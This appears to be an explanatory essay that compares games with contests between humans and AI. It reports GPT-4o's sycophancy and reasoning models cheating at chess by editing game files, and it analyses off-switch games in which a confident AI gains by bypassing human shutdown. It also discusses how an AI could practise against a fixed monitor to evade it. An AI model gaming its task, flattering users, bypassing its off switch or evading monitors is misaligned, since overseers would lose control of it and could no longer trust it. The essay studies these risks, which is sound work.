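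On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. In a later account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the measured results and small user trials looked good, and OpenAI went ahead.

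Nguyen's analysis of Twitter fits this case closely, although he was writing about people. He argues that users press Like in a quick first reaction and rarely go back weeks later to reward a post that turned out to be worth thinking about. Someone who measures her success in Likes will therefore lean towards what pleases immediately. The thumbs-up button has the same bias, and training optimizes for it far more thoroughly than a person chasing Likes does.

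OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models, but the training reward led to a model that flattered users anyway. The company could return to the previous version, much as a chess player can rewind a game against Stockfish. Users complained within days because the flattery was conspicuous. A less visible departure from the guidelines might have lasted longer.

### Whether humanity has an objective to give

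Even if developers solved all these problems and could give an AI system exactly the objective they had in mind, humanity may not have a single objective for them to give it.

Three groups of equal size might disagree about whether to first reinvest the wealth that advanced AI brings for growth, share it out, or spend it on restoring nature.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
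|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth | Sharing | Nature |
| 2 | Sharing | Nature | Growth |
| 3 | Nature | Growth | Sharing |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer growth to sharing, so growth wins that vote by two to one. By the same margin, sharing beats nature with the votes of groups 1 and 2, and nature beats growth with the votes of groups 2 and 3. The majority's preferences therefore run in a circle and give no consistent ranking, even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

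A chairperson could still get a decision by holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. If the first vote is between growth and sharing, growth wins it but then loses to nature. If the first vote is between sharing and nature, growth is the final winner, and if it is between growth and nature, sharing is. The option left out of the first vote wins each time, so the chairperson can decide the result by choosing which two options to put to a vote first.

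A reward model would hide the problem, because it gives each option a single score, and single scores can't represent circular preferences. If every pair comes up equally often and each group supplies a third of the comparisons, all three options get the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although people actually divide two to one on each. If group 1 instead supplies 40% of the comparisons and the other two groups 30% each, growth gets the highest score, even though 60% of the judges prefer nature to growth. Whoever recruits the judges therefore has considerable influence over the objective, perhaps without realising it.

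The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. It isn't clear how often they occur. If three voters each choose one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. With a very large number of voters the figure is nearly 9%, and it rises with the number of options. Real opinions aren't random, though, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles can't occur when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The question of how cautious a chat assistant should be with medical advice might meet those conditions, but the question of what a whole society should aim for probably doesn't, since it involves several things that people value at once.

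Other voting rules don't remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, every rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking has at least one of four serious defects. It fails to produce a consistent group ranking in some cases, overrides a unanimous preference, lets opinions about a third option change the order of the other two, or makes one person's ranking decisive whatever everyone else thinks. The theorem covers only rules based on rankings, so a rule that also counted how strongly people feel could avoid all four, but someone would have to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

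Chin and colleagues count a group that cannot "come together" to choose goals as having lost the ability to set them. That may be too bleak a description of humanity, which makes collective decisions all the time with imperfect procedures. People mostly accept the results of treaties and elections, even when another procedure would have produced different ones. But these results depend partly on the procedure, and therefore on who designs and runs it.

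### Who writes the documents

The companies that build the leading AI models largely choose those models' objectives. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It gives priority to OpenAI's own rules, then to instructions from developers who build products on the model, then to instructions from the user.

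Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, is the primary author of the version published in January 2026, and several colleagues contributed. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream models, but the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. It tells Claude to give high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. However, Anthropic can amend the document that contains these instructions. Anthropic also admits that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match the constitution's description.

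The public has had a little say in both documents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI system. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It later added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers from its models and compared their judgements with the Model Spec. The judgements largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they didn't. In each case the company framed the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

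Customers have another kind of influence, because they can adjust a model's tone and many of its default settings or switch to a competitor. This gives many people control over fairly low-level goals, such as how an assistant talks to them, but the companies decide what nobody may change. Market pressure also differs from considered public opinion. The thumbs-up data that helped make GPT-4o worse almost certainly came from far more people than either survey did, and it rewarded behaviour that many of those people disliked once they noticed it.

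Governments can also write some of the rules. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold the "core socialist values". A democratic legislature could impose its own requirements, and it would have a better claim than a company to represent the public. But it would still have to choose a procedure for settling disagreements and rely on developers to train systems that meet those requirements.

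Humans choose the objective in chess. The same claim about a general AI system is ambiguous and could mislead in two ways. Training may produce an objective that no human chose, as it did when ChatGPT began to flatter people. If training works, the humans who chose are a small number of employees or officials, and everyone else lives with their choice. Better training methods would help with the flattery, but they would also make a system follow its written instructions more faithfully, which would give more influence to whoever writes them.

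## Closed rules and open-ended action

Anyone who gives an AI system an objective also has to decide which ways of achieving it are acceptable. Chess players don't have to do this, because the rules of chess are closed. On each turn, a player has a finite set of legal moves, about 35 in a typical position, and the rules define how the game can end. Wealth and property outside the game don't give a player any extra legal moves.

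The rules of a board game limit what players can do only because someone enforces them. A chess engine can't play an illegal move because its code generates only legal ones. Tournament organisers scan players for phones because the rules alone wouldn't stop anyone from consulting Stockfish during a game.

### What closed rules guarantee

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a paper on whether a chess position has an objective value, independent of the players' psychology. Under the theorem now named after him, in any position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both players can force at least a draw. Schwalbe and Walker, who translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997), point out that Zermelo was more interested in how many moves a player in a winning position needs to win.

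It is easiest to see why the theorem is true by working backwards from finished games, although Zermelo argued differently. Suppose that in noughts and crosses the top row is O X O, the middle row is X O X, the bottom row is empty, and X is to move. O is threatening to complete both diagonals, and X can block only one, so O can force a win. Earlier positions get their values from the positions that can follow them, as in an engine's search. Repeating this step eventually shows that the empty board is a draw. The same procedure would work for chess in principle, but Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are around 10^120 possible games, and nobody knows the value of the starting position.

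In *On Zermelo's theorem*, Amir and Evstigneev (2017) extended the result to every two-player game with complete information, alternating moves and a finite number of stages. In such games, a position can be lost no matter how clever the player is. If the starting position in chess is a draw, as most experts believe, then even a superintelligence couldn't beat someone who never made a mistake.

Zermelo's theorem applies to games between two players with strictly opposed interests, who take turns and see the whole position, with no element of chance. The world meets none of these conditions. Its size is less of a problem than it seems, because the mathematician László Kalmár extended Zermelo's work in the late 1920s to games with infinitely many positions. But Kalmár's extension still assumes a given set of positions and permitted moves, and nobody has such a list for the world.

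Without a complete list of possible actions, nobody can use Zermelo's reasoning to prove that humanity would be in a lost position against a superintelligence, or that it would be safe. An engineer who has blocked every way she can think of for an AI system to get out of its computer hasn't shown that there are no others. A system that planned to resist being switched off would also have trouble ruling out every human response, though a more intelligent planner would presumably overlook fewer.

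### What each side gains from open rules

People have many more options when they aren't bound by the rules of a game. They can turn the machine off, cut the power to the building, pass a law against what it is doing, or send the police. They can also decline to proceed. A chess player must move on her turn, even if every move makes her position worse, but a company can keep a worrying system off the market, and developers have sometimes paused work on one.

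An AI system can take any action that its access allows. A language model typically builds text from a vocabulary of around 100,000 fragments, so there are 10^50 possible ten-fragment messages. Almost all of these are gibberish, and even a brilliant message does nothing until a person or another program acts on it. The number of possible messages starts to matter when developers connect the output to a command line, an email account or a bank account. If they connect it instead to a program that accepts only legal chess moves, the model has about 35 options in a typical position.

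Open rules therefore favour whichever side, human or AI, can reach more of the world and knows what to do with it. People currently own the buildings and the power stations, and AI systems mostly have the access that people give them. But an assistant that can send emails and run programs is more useful than one that can't, so developers have a commercial reason to keep giving their systems more access.

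Who holds these powers also matters. Whoever runs the computers controls the off switch, and the police answer to a government. Most people can only vote, complain or decline to buy the product. A small group that commands an AI system would add the system's new options to those it already has.

### When models changed the game

Some language models have used their access to a computer to get around the rules of a game. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, had models play against the chess engine Stockfish. (Specification gaming means achieving an objective as stated, but in a way that its author didn't intend.) The first version of the study covered seven models, according to Time (2025). As Morris (2025) explains in *Sore loser*, the models played Black and entered their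 moves through a command line, which also let them do other things on the computer. They could also write out their reasoning before each move in a text box called a scratchpad.

OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its chess games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, according to Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025). *MIT Technology Review* counted 11 of 74 games for R1, or about 15%. Both o1-preview and R1 were reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer. Alfaro reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that o1-preview won 6% of its games by cheating, and that the other models didn't cheat unless the researchers prompted them to.

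In an ordinary game against Stockfish, o1-preview's expected score would have been close to zero. It won some games because it could alter the stored game, while Stockfish could only play chess. Elo ratings predict results only when both players are confined to the rules. A human could also beat Stockfish by tampering with the computer.

The wording of the task probably contributed. The models were told to win against a "powerful chess engine", and The Decoder reports that the researchers thought the word "powerful" was enough to trigger o1-preview's behavior. In one losing game, the model wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to beat the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". That is a correct literal reading of the prompt. Suits would say that someone who rearranges the pieces hasn't won at chess, but the researchers didn't state this in the prompt.

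Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, attributes the behaviour to a conflict between the goal and the rules, because once the position is lost, only cheating still serves the stated objective. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing* mentions reinforcement learning as a possible cause, which is plausible because such training rewards whatever gets the desired result. Neither explanation requires the model to have its own aim. The researchers supplied the aim, and the model found a means they hadn't ruled out. The researchers wrote that AI was not close to the takeover in the *Terminator* films, but worried that companies were deploying it faster than anyone could make it safe.

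*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) tested the effect of wording more directly, using the noughts-and-crosses position described above. Of the six possible continuations, O wins four and two are draws, so X can't win even if O blunders. Malmqvist sent each model a written description of an imaginary computer running the game and asked what the model would do next. The description listed the available actions, which included making a move, editing the game's files and quitting. Each model answered only once.

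Malmqvist varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the task. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model chose to edit a file.

| System prompt | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim to win | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Be an evil player who aims to win | 11 | 75 | 48 |
| Do anything to win | 28 | 62 | 36 |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63 | 80 | 81 |
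| Never consider a losing move | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The "creative" prompt had the largest effect. It told the model that it always finds a way to win, "even when it looks hopeless", and in this position the model could win only by changing the game. Malmqvist gives the prompt's average as 77.3%, although his figures for the three models average 74.7%. Without a system prompt, every model made a legal move every time.

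Under the last prompt, the models quit the game in 51% to 66% of their answers. Malmqvist counts this as another way of gaming the task, but every legal move loses against correct play, so quitting was arguably the most faithful way to follow the instruction.

These percentages don't measure how often a model would tamper with a real system. The answers were hypothetical, and Malmqvist acknowledges that listing the editing commands may have prompted the models to suggest editing. He also had no human comparison group, and many people would probably edit the file if someone told them to be creative and gave them the command. The study is better evidence that a few words in the prompt can determine whether a model treats the rules as binding.

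The problem has persisted in more capable models. Mao lists o3, a later OpenAI model, among those that altered the chess game in a substantial fraction of trials. In 2026, developers disclosed that during testing some of their AI agents had acted outside the environments meant to contain them.

### Keeping the off switch in force

Stockfish can't stop anyone from closing the program, but a system that acts in the world might be able to interfere with its own off switch. The switch works only if people maintain it, can reach it in time, and are willing to use it, and if the system doesn't interfere.

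For this reason, some definitions of a safe system require more than stopping on command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that Nate Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 for "corrigible" systems, which tolerate or help with attempts to alter them or turn them off, and tend to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's narrower definition requires a system to shut down when someone presses the button and not to try to prevent or cause the press.

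In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system would have reason to leave its off switch alone. They started from Omohundro's argument that a system with almost any goal would resist being turned off, which Stuart Russell, one of the four authors, had summarized as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They suggested that switching off an advanced system might therefore be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go. But their model shows that the right kind of uncertainty can remove the system's incentive to resist.

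In the game, a system is considering an action. It aims to benefit a particular human but isn't sure whether the action would. She knows whether it would, but can't simply write down her preferences for the system. The system can act at once without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the system off.

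Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The three options have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the system than its other options, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad.

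The benefit comes entirely from the connection between her decision and her interests. If the power failed at random 40% of the time, a system that left itself exposed to the failures and went ahead whenever the power stayed on would get 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 on average, which is worse than switching itself off.

The result weakens if she makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that she decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is then worth

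0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

This falls below zero when e exceeds about 43%. A system facing such an unreliable human does best to switch itself off, which is harmless enough. But if the system is more confident that the action is good, the alternative to waiting is to act without her. The next table keeps the payoffs at +10 and −20 and changes only the system's confidence.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which waiting isn't best | Best option above that rate |
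|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switch itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Act at once |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Act at once |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Act at once |

A system that is certain of what people want gains nothing by letting a person decide whether to switch it off, so even a tiny chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalised the calculation to any beliefs the system might have and any pattern of human error. It mentions stock trading in milliseconds, where a person can't process the information fast enough to choose well. A superintelligence might see most human decisions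 that way, and it would then have a reason to bypass the switch even if it wanted to help.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the system less confident in its own judgement, but a system with too little confidence isn't much use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss of usefulness grew as they gave the system more actions to choose from. The world allows far more actions than chess, so designers have to give up more usefulness there to build a system with an incentive to keep its off switch.

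The system may also be able to learn what the human wants without waiting for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that such a system might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the system can get its information as well as on how uncertain it is.

All of this assumes that the system is already trying to benefit the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such a system as a difficult open problem. A system with a different goal could be very unsure about her preferences and still have no reason to wait for her. The paper instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts shutdown.

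In the mathematics, "the human" is a single person with a single set of preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this person could represent all of humanity, but in practice a system that met every condition of the theorem would defer to whichever organisation held the switch. Other people would benefit only as far as their interests matched the organisation's.

Even a well-meaning system and a human who never reasons badly can have trouble if each knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system, with equal probability. The assistant can see which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version she has. The payoffs are:

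| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with the old system does best to refuse, since she can't tell whether running the code would be worth 3 or −5 to her. A user with the new system does best to agree. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. It doesn't ask about old-version code because it knows that such code never does much harm, while the user can't see which version it has. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the assistant does best to wait less often when the human is given more information or the assistant is given less.

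## Hidden information and hidden intentions

The assistant with the file-deleting code and its user want the same outcome, but they can still go wrong because each sees something the other can't. A chess player, by contrast, sees the whole board, can list every move open to her opponent, and knows that her opponent is trying to checkmate her. Outside the game, any of these may be hidden. A government negotiating an arms treaty may not know how many missiles the other side has, what it could do with them, or whether it intends to keep its word.

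Some writers find this reassuring, but programs can play well without seeing everything. If they couldn't, people could protect themselves by keeping secrets. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* argues that mastery of chess and Go doesn't carry over to the world, partly because players of those games can see all the pieces. It quotes Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, who said in 2018 that most real strategic interactions involve hidden information and that most AI researchers had neglected it. Some of the best evidence that programs can play well with hidden information comes from Brown's later work.

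### Games in which players can't see everything

In Texas hold'em poker, each player holds two cards that nobody else can see. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) presented Pluribus, a program for the six-player game. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, it won about $480 per 100 hands, roughly what elite professionals hope to take from weaker players. Carnegie Mellon University describes another test in which Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, two leading professionals, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost.

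The board game Stratego hides far more information than poker. Each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's identity stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. There are over 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 two-card hands in poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022) presented DeepNash, which learned by self-play and chose its moves without search. It reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform for the game, but the best humans were still stronger.

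Diplomacy, a war game for seven players, hides the players' intentions. Everyone can see where the armies are, but the players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so nobody knows what the others have promised each other. Cicero, a program from the technology company Meta, predicts what each player will do from the position and the conversations so far, plans its own moves, and writes messages to suit them. Meta entered it anonymously in 40 online games in 2022, against 82 people. It scored more than twice their average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, which is a strong result but not a superhuman one.

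Programs have since overtaken the best humans at several games with hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, which plays fog-of-war chess, a variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents a program that plays an online war game.

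| Game | Human opponents | Program's wins, losses and draws | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15, 1, 4 | 85% |
| Stratego | Attendees at the 2025 World Championship | 38, 2, 0 | 95% |
| Fog-of-war chess | Players of varying skill | 97, 3, 0 | 97% |
| Fog-of-war chess | Top-ranked player on Chess.com | 16, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Generals.io | One of the two strongest players | 189, 67, 0 | 74% |
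| Generals.io | The other | 32, 18, 0 | 64% |

Hidden information seems to help the weaker player a little. An 80% score corresponds to an Elo lead of 241 points, much less than any of the earlier estimates of Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. Sokota and colleagues point out that strong play in Stratego involves a lot of deliberate randomness, so competent players beat top players more often than they do in chess. These programs are also much younger than Stockfish, so the gap may grow.

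How reassuring this is depends on the number of contests. Someone with a 20% chance of winning each game has about a 2% chance of winning a best-of-nine match. Her chances would be better if one game decided the match, and much worse if she had to keep playing and could not recover from a single loss.

### How a program plays what it can't see

A chess engine can evaluate a position without knowing how the players would have handled a different one, but a poker engine can't. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot, and a player is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose. She can bet another 100 chips. If she does, her opponent, who can't see her hand, must either match the bet or give up the pot. If she doesn't, they compare hands and the winner takes the 100 chips.

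- If she bets only with winners, her opponent does best to give up whenever she bets. She collects 100 chips half the time, an average of 50.
- If she always bets, her opponent does best to match every bet. She gains 200 half the time and loses 100 half the time, which also averages 50.
- If she bets with every winner and half of her losers, one bet in three is a bluff. Matching a bet then gains her opponent 200 a third of the time and costs 100 otherwise, for an average of zero. She averages 75 chips whatever her opponent does.

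In card games with hidden information, the best way for a player to play a losing hand depends on how she would have played a winning one. Programs for these games try to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually up to a million. On each turn it samples a few hundred from the list and builds a tree of possible continuations, including positions that its opponent might mistake for the real one. It computes an approximate equilibrium for the tree, extends the tree along promising lines, and repeats both steps until time runs out. Then it picks a move, sometimes at random from the best two or three. To keep the tree manageable, it leaves out long chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other is thinking, a shortcut that can fail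 in theory but usually works in practice.

Stratego has too many possible arrangements to list, so Ataraxos uses a neural network to guess the hidden pieces. The network learns from self-play games, where every piece's identity is known. During a game, the program generates several plausible arrangements, plays out its candidate moves against each, and shifts its choice towards the moves that do best on average.

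A program that plays well without seeing its opponent's position also hides its own position well. Secrecy therefore protects people only if they are better than the program at both keeping secrets and guessing them, and the best human players of games with hidden information aren't.

The games make the guessing much easier than elsewhere, because only the state of the game is hidden. The rules of fog-of-war chess guarantee that players always know their own legal moves, and a Stratego player knows which 40 pieces her opponent has, though not where they are. Scoring is as clear as in chess. The programs can also practise on fast, exact simulators, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claims to problems for which people can build one. A company can't replay a negotiation a million times with a record of the other side's private instructions. It also can't list every secret the other side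 might have, and a program that reasons carefully over a list of possibilities can still fail badly if the list leaves out the true one.

A government can hide information from an AI system more easily than most people can. It can keep its plans off networked computers, but most people's messages and purchase records are already on companies' servers, where the system or whoever controls it might be able to read them.

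### Aims that don't show

In all of these games, players know what their opponents ultimately want. Even in Diplomacy, where people lie about their plans, everyone knows that the others are after territory. People don't know this about a general AI system. The player who acquired a second queen in order to lose shows how misleading competent behaviour can be. A system whose aims conflicted with its developers' would have a reason to behave well until it could win an open conflict.

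Good behaviour is evidence of good aims only if a system with bad aims would have been less likely to show it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system has a hidden aim, and the system passes every test. If it would have passed with or without a hidden aim, the probability is still 10%. If each test had a 20% chance of exposing a hidden aim, and a system without one always passed, ten independent passes would reduce the probability to about 1.2%. But tests that share a blind spot aren't independent, and ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

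The public also has to worry about the developers' aims. Companies publish documents on how their models should behave, but outsiders can't easily check how closely the training followed them, or what a company plans to do with a model it hasn't released. If a company secretly trained a model to favour the company's interests, that aim would be hidden from users but known to the developers responsible.

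A chess player can study a rival's past games, but developers can investigate an AI system in ways that no player can investigate a human rival. They can make a thousand copies of the system, put them all in the same situation, change one detail to see what happens, and then reset them so that they forget the experiment. They can also record the activity inside its network while it works.

### What repeated access revealed about KataGo

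Research on the Go engine KataGo shows how much this kind of access can reveal. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, specifically to beat KataGo, which stayed fixed while the adversary learned. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the numbers inside it.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games, so they trained a new adversary against the patched version.

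The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Visits measure how much an engine searches. With 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

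The adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Yudkowsky's character Tessa argued that ratings work because skill is mostly transitive, but it isn't transitive here. A player can beat a far stronger opponent by knowing one thing the opponent gets wrong.

Humans can also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot an enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. Other players have used the attack against several other leading Go programs, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes it as simple enough for an amateur to copy. People had been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited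 the weakness until a program with unlimited attempts found it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but won again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

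| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for the nine-round defence come from different adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits, so the defences made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any particular attack took little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much. They think training on enough different attacks might eventually work. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, and a human who understood the first one could have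 dealt with the rest.

Access to a program doesn't guarantee success against it. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks and 20 games to find a weakness, but won only once. A person gets far fewer attempts than a program does. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, did better, beating KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start in each game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months and that many experts would have considered even one win a success. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026), KataGo opened the final game with a move it had often played in practice. Shin won that game comfortably by concentrating on territory. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

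### Who can inspect whom

Finding a bad aim in a general AI system is harder than finding a weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues' adversary could learn from the result of each game, but developers have no equivalent score for detecting a hidden aim. Looking inside the network helps most when developers already know what they are looking for. Wang and colleagues had examples of KataGo's error, so they could compare its internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a complete ring. They traced the difference to a few parts of one layer. A developer searching for an unknown aim may not have such examples.

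Attempts to defend KataGo also suggest that when a developer catches a model misbehaving and trains it to stop, the training may not prevent similar misbehaviour. KataGo learned to resist particular attacks but remained vulnerable to new variations.

An AI system could also use the same method against its monitors. The kind of low-compute monitoring model Kraus suggests is a fixed program, and a system that could obtain a copy and practise against it might find a weakness equivalent to the ring. Practising against a similar program might be enough, since the attack on KataGo also worked against other engines. Human supervisors are safer in this respect, because nobody can copy them or make them forget a failed attempt, but they are too slow to check everything.

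The side that can inspect the other without being inspected has the advantage. At present that is mainly the developers, who hold the copies of the model, the training records and the access to the network's internals, and who decide what their systems can see of them. This helps developers keep an AI system from steering outcomes. It helps the public much less, because the public usually sees only a model's answers and has to rely on the developers' account of the rest unless outside examiners get similar access.

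## Practice, foresight and how far skill can reach

KataGo became superhuman by playing itself, and Wang and colleagues' adversary found KataGo's weakness by playing against it over and over. An AI system trying to outmanoeuvre a government couldn't practise on that government first. Even with practice, it might not do much better than experienced politicians, because some events are so unpredictable that extra intelligence hardly helps.

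### What cheap practice is worth

Board games are easy for a program to practise. The rules are all it takes to simulate a game perfectly and determine the result exactly, and a game ends within a few hundred moves. A programmer can set up any position again and have the program try a different move. In self-play, one copy of the program wins whenever the other loses, so even a program that plays terribly gets examples of winning to learn from.

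Outside games, a learner may have to complete many steps before finding out whether a plan worked. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of getting through n steps is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% for 10 steps and 0.5% for 50. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), call this a fundamental obstacle to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what works. A system that almost never succeeds gets very little information about how to succeed.

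Being able to go back makes an enormous difference. The table shows the average number of steps a learner needs to complete the whole series if they recognise a dead end immediately.

| Length of series | Attempts that succeed | Steps needed if each failure means starting again | Steps needed if the learner can return to its last good position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 19 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1,930 | 56 |
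| 100 | 0.003% | 376,000 | 111 |

Going from 50 steps to 100 doubles the work for a learner that can go back, and multiplies it by almost 200 for one that can't. Some work outside games allows going back. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file and a chemist can repeat a failed reaction, but nobody can rerun an election with one decision changed.

Self-driving cars show how learning slows down when practice is dangerous. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In both cases, better performance led to better training data, which improved performance again. AlphaZero went through this loop in a few hours. The cars took over two decades, because developers could let them drive in harder conditions only when it was safe enough.

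People also find it hard to become skilled when they get little feedback. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose members perform well or badly. Shanteau classed chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters as good performers, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers as poor ones. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. A shortage of feedback would therefore make it harder for an AI system to learn statecraft, but the statesmen opposing it would also have had little useful practice.

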